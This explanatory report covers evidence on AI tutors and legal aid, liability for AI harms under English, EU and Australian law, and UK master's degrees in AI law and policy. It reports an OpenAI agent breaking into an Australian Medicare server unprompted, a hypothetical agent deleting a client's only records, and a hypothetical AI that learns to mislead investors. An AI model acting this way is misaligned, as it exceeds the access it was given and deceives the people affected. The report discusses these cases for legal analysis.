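Education researchers can compare results from different exams using the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose an exam has an average mark of 50 and an SD of 10. If the marks follow the usual bell shape, about two-thirds of students score between 40 and 60. An effect of 0.2 SD equals two marks. On an exam where everybody scored between 45 and 55, the same effect would be much less than two marks, but it would move a student past just as many classmates.

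One of the trials, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), ran for eight weeks in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone and involved 1,763 students. Researchers randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes to use Google's AI tutor in two of their four weekly lessons. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and their teachers planned the lessons and led a discussion afterwards.

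Scores rose by 0.26 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range ran from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company set the tests and scored them without knowing who had used the tutor. The trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of everything that came with it, including the devices and the new style of lesson. Google and Fab AI accept this, and describe the teachers' part as essential.

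Stronger students gained more. The researchers estimate that a student who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD. The class as a whole learned more, but the gap between stronger and weaker students probably widened.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Tennessee students who were behind in mathematics. They randomly chose one or two year groups in each of 18 schools to practise on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, during daily catch-up sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available beside every exercise and gave hints instead of answers. Over two school years, the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. The researchers found no clear differences between groups of students, though they could have missed moderate ones.

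The AI may have contributed very little to the students' gains, which were about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but a typical student ignored it on two days out of three and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Many students in the comparison group were also getting help from other practice software.

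In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, focuses on a different figure from the same trial. His figure, 0.14 SD, is the estimated effect of taking part for the whole of the second year. It may be the better figure for a parent whose child will attend every session. The lower figure covers everyone the researchers assigned to the programme, including students who improved enough to leave the catch-up class, and a school district has to budget for them all.

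Even the lower figure may be good value, since the programme cost about $15 per student per year. Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring at roughly 0.3 SD and the cost of intensive programmes at several thousand dollars. At $3,000 per student, human tutoring would cost $100 for each hundredth of an SD, compared with about $2 for the software. A district with little money might reasonably choose the software, but a child who is far behind needs the larger effect of tutoring.

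In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at a large public university in the United States, with 2,379 students, to teach with or without an AI tutor that used the course materials to answer questions. In courses where some sections had the tutor and others didn't, it lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence for it was weaker. Grades fell more than twice as much for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

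These students' recorded participation on the course website also fell, by 0.90 standard deviations. Some of this drop is harmless, because a student who asks the tutor about a deadline doesn't need to look it up. But participation also included taking quizzes and handing in work. Nearly three-quarters of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for comments on the student's own work. The grades may therefore have fallen because students learned less, handed in less work, or both.

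A month later, another group reported the opposite result. For *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Bray and colleagues helped instructors build AI tools they thought would suit their classes, and randomly decided which classes got them first. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 SD. Li and colleagues think the results differed because earlier researchers imposed a tool on instructors. This is plausible but incomplete, because the instructors in the unsuccessful trial had also chosen the tutor's materials and how it taught. The successful trial covered mostly mathematical and technical courses, and measured exam results instead of final grades.

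Depending on which of these trials she quoted, an education minister could argue that AI tutors work, make little difference or do harm. Before paying for a tutor in all the schools that will use it, she would be sensible to test that tutor in some of them.

### AI and access to justice

Saving staff time is more likely to benefit the public in legal advice. Legal aid organisations, which advise people who can't afford a lawyer, commonly turn clients away because their staff have no time. Saving lawyers' time could therefore let them help more people, unlike saving the officers' time in the housing example, which achieved nothing because the nurse was the bottleneck.

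In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave 91 legal aid professionals in the United States access to paid AI tools. Some of them, chosen at random, also received extra help, such as examples from colleagues and advice sessions. About nine in ten participants said the tools made them more productive, and three-quarters planned to keep using them. Those who had the extra help reported better results on several measures.

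Everyone in the trial got the AI, and the lottery decided only who got the extra help. The trial is therefore better evidence about how to introduce the tools than about whether they work. Staff judged their own productivity, as in the Copilot surveys. The study did not establish how many more people got advice or kept their homes as a result.

AI that lets a legal aid service take more clients does not necessarily improve it. Suppose a lawyer who used to take 200 cases a year can now take 220, but the AI's mistakes lose one winnable case in every 50. Twenty more people get help, and four or five clients lose cases they should have won. Most people would probably accept that if the new clients were facing eviction and the mistakes cost the others small sums. They would hesitate if the mistakes led to evictions and the new clients had only small sums at stake. A Capstone team working on access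 to justice would need to find out what was at stake for each group, and few students could do so within a year because court cases are slow.

Legal and policy staff in the British trial were less enthusiastic. They told the Department for Business and Trade that Copilot helped with simple tasks but was not especially useful for their main work, where every word of a legal text has to be right. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these staff may well rate the tool differently now.

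### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

In the legal aid example, someone must judge how many lost cases would be acceptable in exchange for serving the new clients, and no experiment can settle that. Writers on public benefit disagree about where such judgements should come from.

On one view, public benefit means welfare, or how well people's lives go. Officials should therefore measure the effects on everyone, put them on a common scale as best they can, and choose whatever does the most good. They can give extra weight to people who are badly off. The Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on public spending, has suggested a weighting under which £1 for a household on half the median income counts as about £2.50.

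The best argument for this view is that it includes people who will never take part in discussions about the service. A family that would have kept its home if the legal aid office had used AI won't come to a meeting about it, because they don't know they would have been helped. Measurement can also correct people's impressions. Li and colleagues found that students learned more but were no more satisfied with their courses, so a university that relied on satisfaction ratings might have dropped something that worked.

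The other view is that a use of AI benefits the public if citizens would accept it after deliberation, which means hearing the evidence, questioning experts and listening to one another. Its supporters point out that somebody first has to choose what to measure. The Tennessee researchers measured mathematics scores, but a parent might care as much about whether her daughter still asks a teacher for help, and an economist has no special authority to tell her she is wrong. Public services also act on people who mostly cannot go elsewhere, so those people are owed reasons they could accept as well as good average results.

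Deliberation can produce answers that a formula would miss. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries, each of 18 people who met for five days. The jurors had to choose between more accurate AI and AI whose decisions could be explained. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For choosing between job applicants and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme, they thought an explanation mattered at least as much. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected applicant may want to know what to do differently or whether to complain.

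Someone who favours measuring welfare can reply that 36 people are a very small part of the public, and that none of them was waiting for a kidney at the time. A majority may also accept an arrangement because the harm will fall on somebody else. In the housing example, the software prevented ten wrongful refusals a year, but nearly all the remaining ones fell on families who had filled in the form in their second language. A jury of fluent English speakers might readily approve it. Supporters of deliberation would say that such a jury had not deliberated properly, because the people who stood to lose had to be able to accept the result too. That is a good answer, but it gives a small group something close to a veto, and the ten families a year whom the software spares might reasonably object to that.

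Deliberation seems the better way to choose the outcomes and decide how much unfairness to tolerate, but measurement seems the only way to find out whether the software delivers those outcomes. A jury asked to judge Copilot today could learn from these trials that civil servants like it and believe it saves them about 25 minutes a day, but not whether any benefit claims were settled sooner.

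## Legal responsibility: who pays or is punished when AI causes harm

English law does not treat an AI system as a person, so anyone it harms has to find a person or organisation to hold liable. Few such cases have reached the courts, so lawyers mostly have to predict what judges would do. Lavy, Munden and colleagues made the fullest attempt in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The taskforce published the statement on 7 July 2026. It is 130 pages long, according to the Law Gazette, and does not bind any court.

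The UKJT concludes that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. But a case can be dealt with by finding that nobody is liable, so this conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds.

### An agent deletes a baker's records

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. In an invented case, an accounting firm buys one from a software company, which built it on a large developer's language model. A partner tells the agent to remove duplicate files from clients' folders. It deletes the only copies of a baker's sales records for the past six years, along with family photographs she kept in the same folder. Rebuilding the accounts costs her £4,000, a late tax return brings a £1,200 penalty, and a specialist charges £900 to recover the photographs.

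Her easiest claim is against the accountants, because she has a contract with them. A professional who agrees to do a job must normally use reasonable care and skill, and using AI does not lower the standard. She could also sue them for negligence, which covers careless harm whether or not there is a contract. She would have to prove that they owed her a duty of care, broke it by acting unreasonably, and caused her a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates by doing so.

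To decide whether the firm was careless, a judge would weigh the likelihood and size of the loss against the cost of preventing it. Suppose the agent destroys something important once in 10,000 jobs, and the firm gives it 5,000 jobs a year. The firm should then expect a loss like the baker's every two years, or about £3,050 a year on average. If backups cost £300 a year, it was probably careless not to keep them. Causation is also easy to prove without knowing why the agent deleted the files, since a backup would have saved them.

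The baker would find it harder to win a claim against the software company. She has no contract with it, and English courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which is how they might well classify the loss of digital records. She would also need to identify something the company did wrong. If she says it should have tested the agent more, she must show that better testing would probably have revealed the fault. If the experts put the chance at 40%, she would normally get nothing, rather than 40% of the damages, because civil courts treat a fact as proved only if it is more likely than not.

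The baker would need an expert even to reach that 40%, and the expert may need test records that the company regards as trade secrets. A £6,100 claim would normally go to the small claims track, where winners recover very little of what they spend on lawyers and experts. She would do better to argue that the agent should have asked before deleting anything, since she could make that case without explaining the model.

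The developer of the underlying model is even further removed from the harm. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks careless users and the makers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models. It compares such a developer to a knife manufacturer, who is not normally liable for a stabbing. But that comparison is about criminals who misuse AI, and nobody misused this agent. When a system acts autonomously, the UKJT considers it "highly likely" that the developer, the business using it or both would be liable, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of act. That exception would probably not apply here, because deleting the wrong file is an easily foreseeable error.

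Several defendants can also be liable for the same harm. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* describes the taskforce's example of a hospital trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool. The trust cannot avoid liability to an injured patient by blaming the developer, but it can pay the patient and then seek a contribution from the developer. The accountants might similarly try to recover the baker's £6,100 from the software company, but their contract may limit the company's liability to the price of a year's subscription. An English court can strike out an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms. If the limit stands, the accountants bear most of the cost of the software's mistake.

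### When nobody was careless

Product liability is meant for cases where fault is hard to prove. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, an injured person can sue a producer without proving that it was careless. She must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused an injury or damaged property meant for private use. The producer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

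This route would not help the baker, because software on its own probably does not count as "goods", as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains, and most of what she lost was for her business.

| Whom she could sue in England | What she must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The accountants, in contract or negligence | They failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her loss | Small, because they kept no backup |
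| The software company, in negligence | It owed her a duty, designed or tested the agent carelessly, and so caused her loss | Her loss may count as purely financial, and the evidence is expensive |
| The model developer, in negligence | The same, about the model | It is further from her and did not design the agent |
| Either company, in product liability | The agent or model was a defective product that damaged private property | It is software, and the records were for business |

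In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a cleaning robot that injures a baby. Its makers designed it to avoid people and tested it thoroughly, and nobody can find out whether it mistook the baby for rubbish. A court could still call the harm foreseeable, because a claimant only has to show that this general kind of accident was a risk, however small. But the parents' negligence claim fails if the makers took every reasonable precaution.

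The 1987 Act would probably cover the robot, since it is a physical object, but the parents would still have to prove a defect. An expert can examine a kettle with faulty wiring and compare it with a sound one, but a robot may clean safely 10,000 times before it injures someone. In an abstract featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues that AI products are hard to assess under the usual test because they exhibit "behavior" instead of a fixed condition. A judge could compare the robot with a careful human cleaner, other robots or a perfect robot, and the verdict might depend on which comparison the judge chose.

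### Self-driving cars: a defendant chosen in advance

Parliament has legislated for self-driving cars rather than leaving the question to the courts. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself on British roads only if the government has authorised it and a company has accepted responsibility for how it drives. While the system is in control, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. That person must still take over when the car issues a proper request, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car drives badly, regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The company and its senior managers can be prosecuted for hiding safety information.

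An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first. An injured cyclist, for example, has to show that the car caused the accident, but not which line of code was wrong or who wrote it. The insurer, which has the money and experts to argue about fault, can then try to recover the payment from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

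This is the neatest answer yet to the problem of many parties in one chain. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so it is still largely untested. It would also be hard to copy for office software, because cars already had registration plates and compulsory insurance, while the baker's accountants could install an agent in an afternoon without telling anyone.

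### Europe drops one law and keeps another

The European Commission proposed two laws in September 2022. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sued for fault. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant proved a relevant breach of duty and met certain other conditions, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

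The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. They cover software, including AI, however the customer receives it, except free open-source software supplied outside any business. A company can also be liable for a defective update, or for failing to supply a security update while it still controls the software. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the directive also removes the old €500 deduction from claims for property damage.

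The directive's rules on evidence would help claimants when software is opaque. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence she needs, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the court can also presume either or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The company may then try to prove the opposite.

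If the baker lived in Lyon, she could use these rules against the software company, and possibly against the model developer as the maker of a defective component. She could claim the roughly €1,000 it cost to recover the photographs, because the directive covers the destruction of private data. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so contract law and ordinary fault rules would still govern any claim over the sales records and the tax penalty. The accountants would not be liable under the directive, since they only used the agent.

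Purely financial loss is the largest omission. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the new protection against physical harm with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear losses from an AI agent. Someone whose shopping agent buys the wrong plane ticket has lost money but suffered no injury and lost no data, so she will have to rely on her contract. The withdrawn directive might have helped some people in her position.

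Some claimants will also have to wait. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky, so the country will almost certainly be late. Until the law passes, an Austrian could not sue a company under the directive, because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. A court would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible, and in some circumstances the claimant could seek compensation from the state for its delay. CMS's *Product Liability reform* reports that Northern Ireland is due to adopt the directive by the same deadline. A person in Belfast may therefore soon have stronger rights against a software company than a person in London.

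### Britain reconsiders

The Law Commission's 2025 paper set out where "liability gaps" might appear, meaning harms for which no person is liable, and recommended no reforms. It observed that a gap is not always a mistake, but a gap is a problem if it defeats the purpose of liability, for instance by leaving a company with no reason to make its product safer.

Criminal law also has gaps, because many crimes require knowledge or recklessness. The Commission imagines a company whose AI writes to investors and learns that false statements sell more. No employee reads the messages. Misleading investors knowingly or recklessly is a crime, but the company did not know about the false statements. It was reckless only if it recognised the risk and unreasonably took it. A rule like this could reward managers for not checking the messages. Prosecutors would have a better case if the managers had received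 a warning or switched off a check to save money.

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (December 2025) calls the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose". The Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, which runs until 14 January 2027. Its *Product liability* page lists the main proposals: treating software and AI as products, compensating people for destroyed data, and presuming a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The Commission expects to report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act.

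The Commission and the UKJT seem to disagree about whether English law is adequate mostly because they are answering different questions. The UKJT asked whether judges could apply the existing law to AI, and they can. In the baker's case, for example, they would probably make the accountants pay. The Commission is asking whether the 1987 Act produces good results. The UKJT's own account gives the Commission a reason to doubt that it does, because where nobody is at fault and the Act does not apply, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means the victim bears it.

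### Lawyers and the cases that did not exist

English courts have found it easier to decide who is responsible when a lawyer uses AI. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two sets of lawyers who had cited invented judgments.

In the first case, a homeless man challenged his council's failure to accommodate him, and his trainee barrister wrote a legal document citing five cases that did not exist. A judge thought the legal argument itself was reasonable, but ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. She denied using AI to write the document, but the High Court later concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included false citations.

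The second was a claim for about £90 million against a bank. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking, though clients normally rely on their solicitors for legal research.

The High Court referred the barrister and the solicitors to their professional regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, but chose not to begin them, partly because she was so junior. It warned that lawyers could expect severe sanctions in future, up to a police referral in the worst cases. It also told the heads of the profession that guidance alone was not enough.

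Later courts have followed this approach. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, referred another barrister to his regulator after he relied on a judgment that ChatGPT had invented. Pratt's *Lawyers using AI* describes how the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure, has since consulted on rules for using AI to prepare court documents.

A lawyer signs the document, already has a duty not to mislead the court, and can look up a citation in a minute or two. The baker's accountants could not have checked the agent's reasoning as quickly. The UKJT thinks a professional could also be negligent for not using AI where a reasonably careful colleague would have. A solicitor with 50,000 documents to search may eventually be accused of this.

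### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government computer system without being asked to. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password.

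Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct who knew about this.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
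| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The Australian government took about nine days to pass the news to its leaders. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the incident in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI about the delay. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached!* that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

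OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. The agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file.

If an employee had done this deliberately, the obvious charge would have been under Australia's Criminal Code, which makes it an offence to access restricted data without permission. The offender must intend the access and know it is unauthorised. An AI agent cannot commit the offence because it is not a person. A company can be guilty through its staff, or because its culture encouraged or tolerated the crime, but prosecutors would still have to connect the access to human conduct. An engineer who asked for research on medical spending did not intend the agent to access restricted data. Evidence that managers knew such agents hacked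 websites, and let them carry on, would strengthen the case considerably.

Civil claims face different difficulties. Australian consumer law treats software as goods, which would have helped the baker. But its product liability rules apply only to goods that a business has supplied, and OpenAI was using this agent itself. The revised European directive would probably not apply either, for a similar reason. In negligence, Services Australia could argue that OpenAI was careless to give internet access to an agent without safeguards. But Services Australia seems to have lost mainly staff time and the cost of investigating, and Australian courts, like English ones, restrict claims for purely financial loss.

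The late notice may not have broken Australia's main data breach law, which requires organisations that hold personal information to report serious breaches of that information. OpenAI says the agent reached no personal information. Even if it had, the duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the information. The government now plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. Requiring developers to report such incidents within days would fill the clearest gap, and would work even when the damage is too small to justify a lawsuit.

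### Should developers pay?

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it, and thinks users often have too little power or knowledge to do so.

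In the baker's case, that principle could support holding either the software company or the accountants liable. Suppose the company could spend £500,000 to make its agent ask before deleting files, and 50,000 firms use the agent. The fix would cost £10 a firm, compared with £300 a year for each firm's backups, so the law should encourage the company to make it. But perhaps the accountants had given the agent access to every client's folder when the job involved only two. They could have prevented the loss in ten minutes, but would have no reason to if the software company had to pay for everything. This favours dividing the bill according to what each could have done to prevent the loss, which English courts can already do when both are liable.

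In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, reports that the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That closely fits the Medicare breach, in which the agent's action was unintended and Services Australia was not a customer. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Separately, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

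Opponents of stricter liability say it will slow useful inventions and favour large companies, which can afford insurance. European politicians are debating this again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks new products deserve an exemption, but a charger's maker can test it for its one use, while the developer of a general-purpose model cannot test it for everything that 50,000 firms may use it for.

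The objection is weaker for harms that a developer can anticipate, such as an agent that deletes files or breaks into websites. It is weaker still when the developer itself is running the agent, as OpenAI was, because there is no customer to share the blame. A sensible law might make developers pay for those harms without proof of fault, and apply negligence rules to harms from unusual uses. Courts would have to decide which category a harm belongs to, but they already make similar judgments about foreseeable harm.

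### Could the AI itself be liable?

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and be sued. Legislators could in principle give an AI system the same status. The system would not have to be conscious, since the law has already recognised temples in India and a river in New Zealand as persons. The European Parliament raised the idea for robots in 2017, and a group of experts replied in an open letter that granting robots this status would be legally and ethically inappropriate.

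The Law Commission's paper gives three reasons for granting AI legal personality. Victims would always have someone to sue, developers might innovate more if they were shielded from claims, and an AI that could lose money might learn to behave well. Its main reasons against are that developers could use the AI as a "liability shield" and that somebody would have to arrange for it to hold money.

Legal personality for an AI agent helps victims only if it gives them access to money they could not otherwise reach. If the accountants' agent were a legal person with an empty bank account, the baker could win £6,100 from it and collect nothing. She would be paid if the law required every agent to carry insurance. She would also be paid if the law required the software company to insure the agent, as it requires insurance for cars, and then no one would have to decide whether the agent is a person.

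Pope Leo XIV objected on moral grounds to granting AI systems rights or legal personhood. On 30 October 2026, he told AI scientists that doing so risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Companies are legal persons too, and courts can still punish a director who commits fraud, as a supporter of AI personhood could point out. But the law deliberately protects shareholders, who normally risk only what they invested. If the owners of an AI system had the same protection, a developer could put its riskiest agent into a separate legal person with very little money and keep the profits from its other agents.

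The argument about incentives may become stronger. The Law Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough to deserve legal personality, but expects the option to attract more attention as AI improves. Fines could then directly affect the behaviour of an agent that had its own money and planned how to keep it. But its developer could train it to avoid harm without giving it money, and would have a strong reason to do so if the developer had to pay for the harm.

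## Degrees in AI law, ethics and policy at other universities

Cambridge took its first students for a master's degree in AI ethics in October 2021, six years before Oxford expects to start teaching the MSc. Few laws dealt specifically with AI at the time, and Cambridge built its degree around ethics, history and philosophy. Queen Mary University of London followed with a law degree in September 2025, the year after the EU passed its AI Act. In the summer of 2026, eight days apart, Imperial College London and Oxford announced degrees that combine law with computing.

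Universities seem to have started with ethics, then added law and later computing, though not always in that order. By March 2025 Northeastern University London was offering an MSc in Artificial Intelligence and Ethics that taught machine learning alongside its effects on society, according to Prospects. Applicants did not need a background in computing, though the university preferred those with an A level in mathematics, an exam that English pupils usually take at 18.

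### Cambridge: a part-time degree in ethics

Cambridge offers a Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI, teaches it with the university's department for adult learners. It is a two-year part-time course taught partly online, as it was when the student newspaper Varsity reported its launch in *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*.

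Students who start in 2027 will take four modules, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*. The first covers the nature and history of AI, the second its ethical and social challenges, and the third ways of governing it, from regulation to activism. The fourth covers research methods from fields including philosophy, literary studies and forecasting. Students also write a 15,000-word dissertation worth half the marks.

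The degree includes very little computing. The technical foundations of AI are one of four topics in the first module, and the work for that module carries 8% of the degree's marks. If the four topics counted equally, the technical foundations would account for 2%.

Cambridge normally requires a 2:1, the second-highest class of British bachelor's degree, but also considers people with relevant professional experience. Applicants have to submit a piece of writing and propose a dissertation topic before they start, so the course probably suits people who already have a specific concern about AI. Cambridge plans to admit about 65 students and receives an average of four applications per place.

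Mastersportal's page for *AI Ethics and Society* lists fees of £14,256 and £21,380 a year, presumably for home and overseas students. It doesn't give the year of entry. Over two years, the fees would total about £28,500 and £42,800.

### Queen Mary and the law schools

The Centre for Commercial Law Studies at Queen Mary University of London runs a Master of Laws (LLM) in AI and the Law. The university's *Queen Mary launches two new LLM Programmes* introduced it alongside a degree in fashion law.

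Of the degree's 180 credits, 60 come from three compulsory modules on AI regulation and rights, AI in settling disputes, and the AI laws of different countries. Another 60 come from modules on AI and finance, tax, competition, security and intellectual property, according to Queen Mary University of London's *LLM, Diploma and Certificate Modules*. The dissertation is worth 30 credits, and students can take the last 30 from almost any of the more than 200 modules the law school lists.

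None of the AI modules has a technical title, although some teachers may well explain how the technology works. A lawyer who wants to advise businesses would find these commercial subjects more directly useful than most of what Oxford has announced, but would still need someone else to explain what the software does.

UCAS's *AI and the Law at Queen Mary University of London* gives the entry requirement as a 2:1 in law or in a degree with substantial law content, so a programmer or a politics graduate normally can't apply. A law graduate with a 2:2, the next class down, may get in with further legal qualifications or experience. Students can get some practical experience, without building anything, by joining a clinic that gives free legal advice to start-ups and non-profits.

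For entry in September 2026, Postgraduate Search lists a home fee of £20,950, and Hotcourses Abroad's *LLM AI and the Law* lists an overseas fee of £33,000. Oxford's home fee for the MSc a year later will be about two-thirds higher than that home fee.

People who mainly want a grounding in AI law can study it at less selective universities. Brunel University of London accepts graduates with a 2:2 in subjects such as politics, business and computer science for its LLM in Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Technology, according to Prospects. Liverpool John Moores University's *LLM Artificial Intelligence and Law* describes a 12-month degree that students can begin in January or September.

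### Imperial and the claim to be first

Imperial's MSc in AI, Economics and Policy is the closest of these degrees to Oxford's. The university's business school and Department of Computing will jointly run the one-year, full-time course, starting in September 2027. It is mainly for recent graduates and people early in their careers.

Imperial College London's *AI, Economics and Policy* has five compulsory modules. The first teaches students from different backgrounds the basics of law, economics and Python programming. The others cover the economics of digital markets, the regulation of algorithms, the law at each stage of AI's supply chain, and the ethics of managing AI. Students also choose six or seven of 20 electives and finish with an individual project or an internship.

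The technical content of Imperial College London's *MSc AI, Economics & Policy* will depend largely on a student's electives. According to the course descriptions, one student could spend the year on machine learning, the mathematics behind it, generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), while another could choose marketing, business models, digital assets and online marketplaces. Compulsory programming would fill about 3% of the taught course if all the modules were the same size and Python took up a third of the first module.

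Imperial asks for a 2:1 in a relevant subject, and its business school expects all applicants to have at least basic mathematics. Imperial opened applications on 20 August 2026, before it had set a fee and while the degree was still subject to the university's approval. The first round closed on 29 September, so applicants in that round had to commit to a first choice without knowing the fee.

*Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree*, by Lee and Singleton, describes the degree as the first in the country to "combine technical AI training with economics, law and governance in a single curriculum". Its headline makes the broader claim that this is the UK's first master's degree focused on AI's economic and policy impact. Imperial Business School's *Imperial launches first master’s degree*, which journalists received on 29 July, has a headline that makes a still broader claim by omitting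 the UK.

The long version of the claim holds when compared with the earlier degrees. Cambridge teaches governance but hardly any computing, Queen Mary teaches law, and Northeastern combined machine learning with ethics. None of them makes economics a main subject. But a claim to be first is much easier to defend when it covers four subjects rather than two, and most of the technical teaching at Imperial is optional. Tech Corridor's *Taming the Terminators* called Cambridge's degree the UK's first in the responsible use of AI. Queen Mary claimed to be first only for fashion law.

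The shorter headlines are harder to justify, because Cambridge students were already comparing governments' AI policies. Imperial was also first only in announcing its combination of subjects. It expects to start teaching in the same academic year as Oxford, whose course will cover many of the same topics but replace most of the economics with politics.

### The four degrees compared

| | Oxford MSc | Cambridge | Queen Mary | Imperial |
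|---|---|---|---|---|
| First students | Expected 2027–28 | October 2021 | September 2025 | September 2027 |
| Run by | Law and politics departments | AI research centre and adult-learning department | Commercial law centre | Business school and computing department |
| Length | 12 months full-time | Two years part-time | One year full-time or two part-time | One year full-time |
| Main compulsory subjects | Law, governance, computational social science | Ethics, history, governance, research methods | AI regulation, disputes, comparative law | Economics, law, ethics, basic Python |
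| Compulsory computing | One of three streams | Part of one module | None by title | Part of one module |
| Largest piece of work | Group project to build something | 15,000-word dissertation | Dissertation | Individual project or internship |
| Entry | Strong results in any of many subjects | 2:1 or relevant experience | Usually a 2:1 with substantial law | 2:1 in a relevant subject |
| Home fee | £34,850 | £14,256 a year | £20,950 | Not set |
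| Overseas fee | £52,630 | £21,380 a year | £33,000 | Not set |

The fees are for different years, so small gaps between them mean little.

The subject a university puts first will probably affect which problems its graduates notice. Suppose the council with the housing software hires one graduate of each degree and asks them whether to renew the contract. The Queen Mary graduate reads the contract to see who pays if the software wrongly refuses a family. The Imperial graduate looks at what rival products cost and how hard it would be to switch. The Cambridge graduate asks whether a council should rank families by a predicted score at all. The Oxford graduate runs 200 old applications through the software and compares the results with the council's rules.

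These descriptions exaggerate the differences, because all four degrees teach some law and some ethics. Still, only the last of these graduates would find out how often the software is wrong, and Oxford is the only one of the four that requires every student to build and test something. Imperial students can build an AI system for their individual project or take an internship instead. Imperial and Cambridge may still suit future doctoral students better, because students there finish with a substantial piece of their own work.

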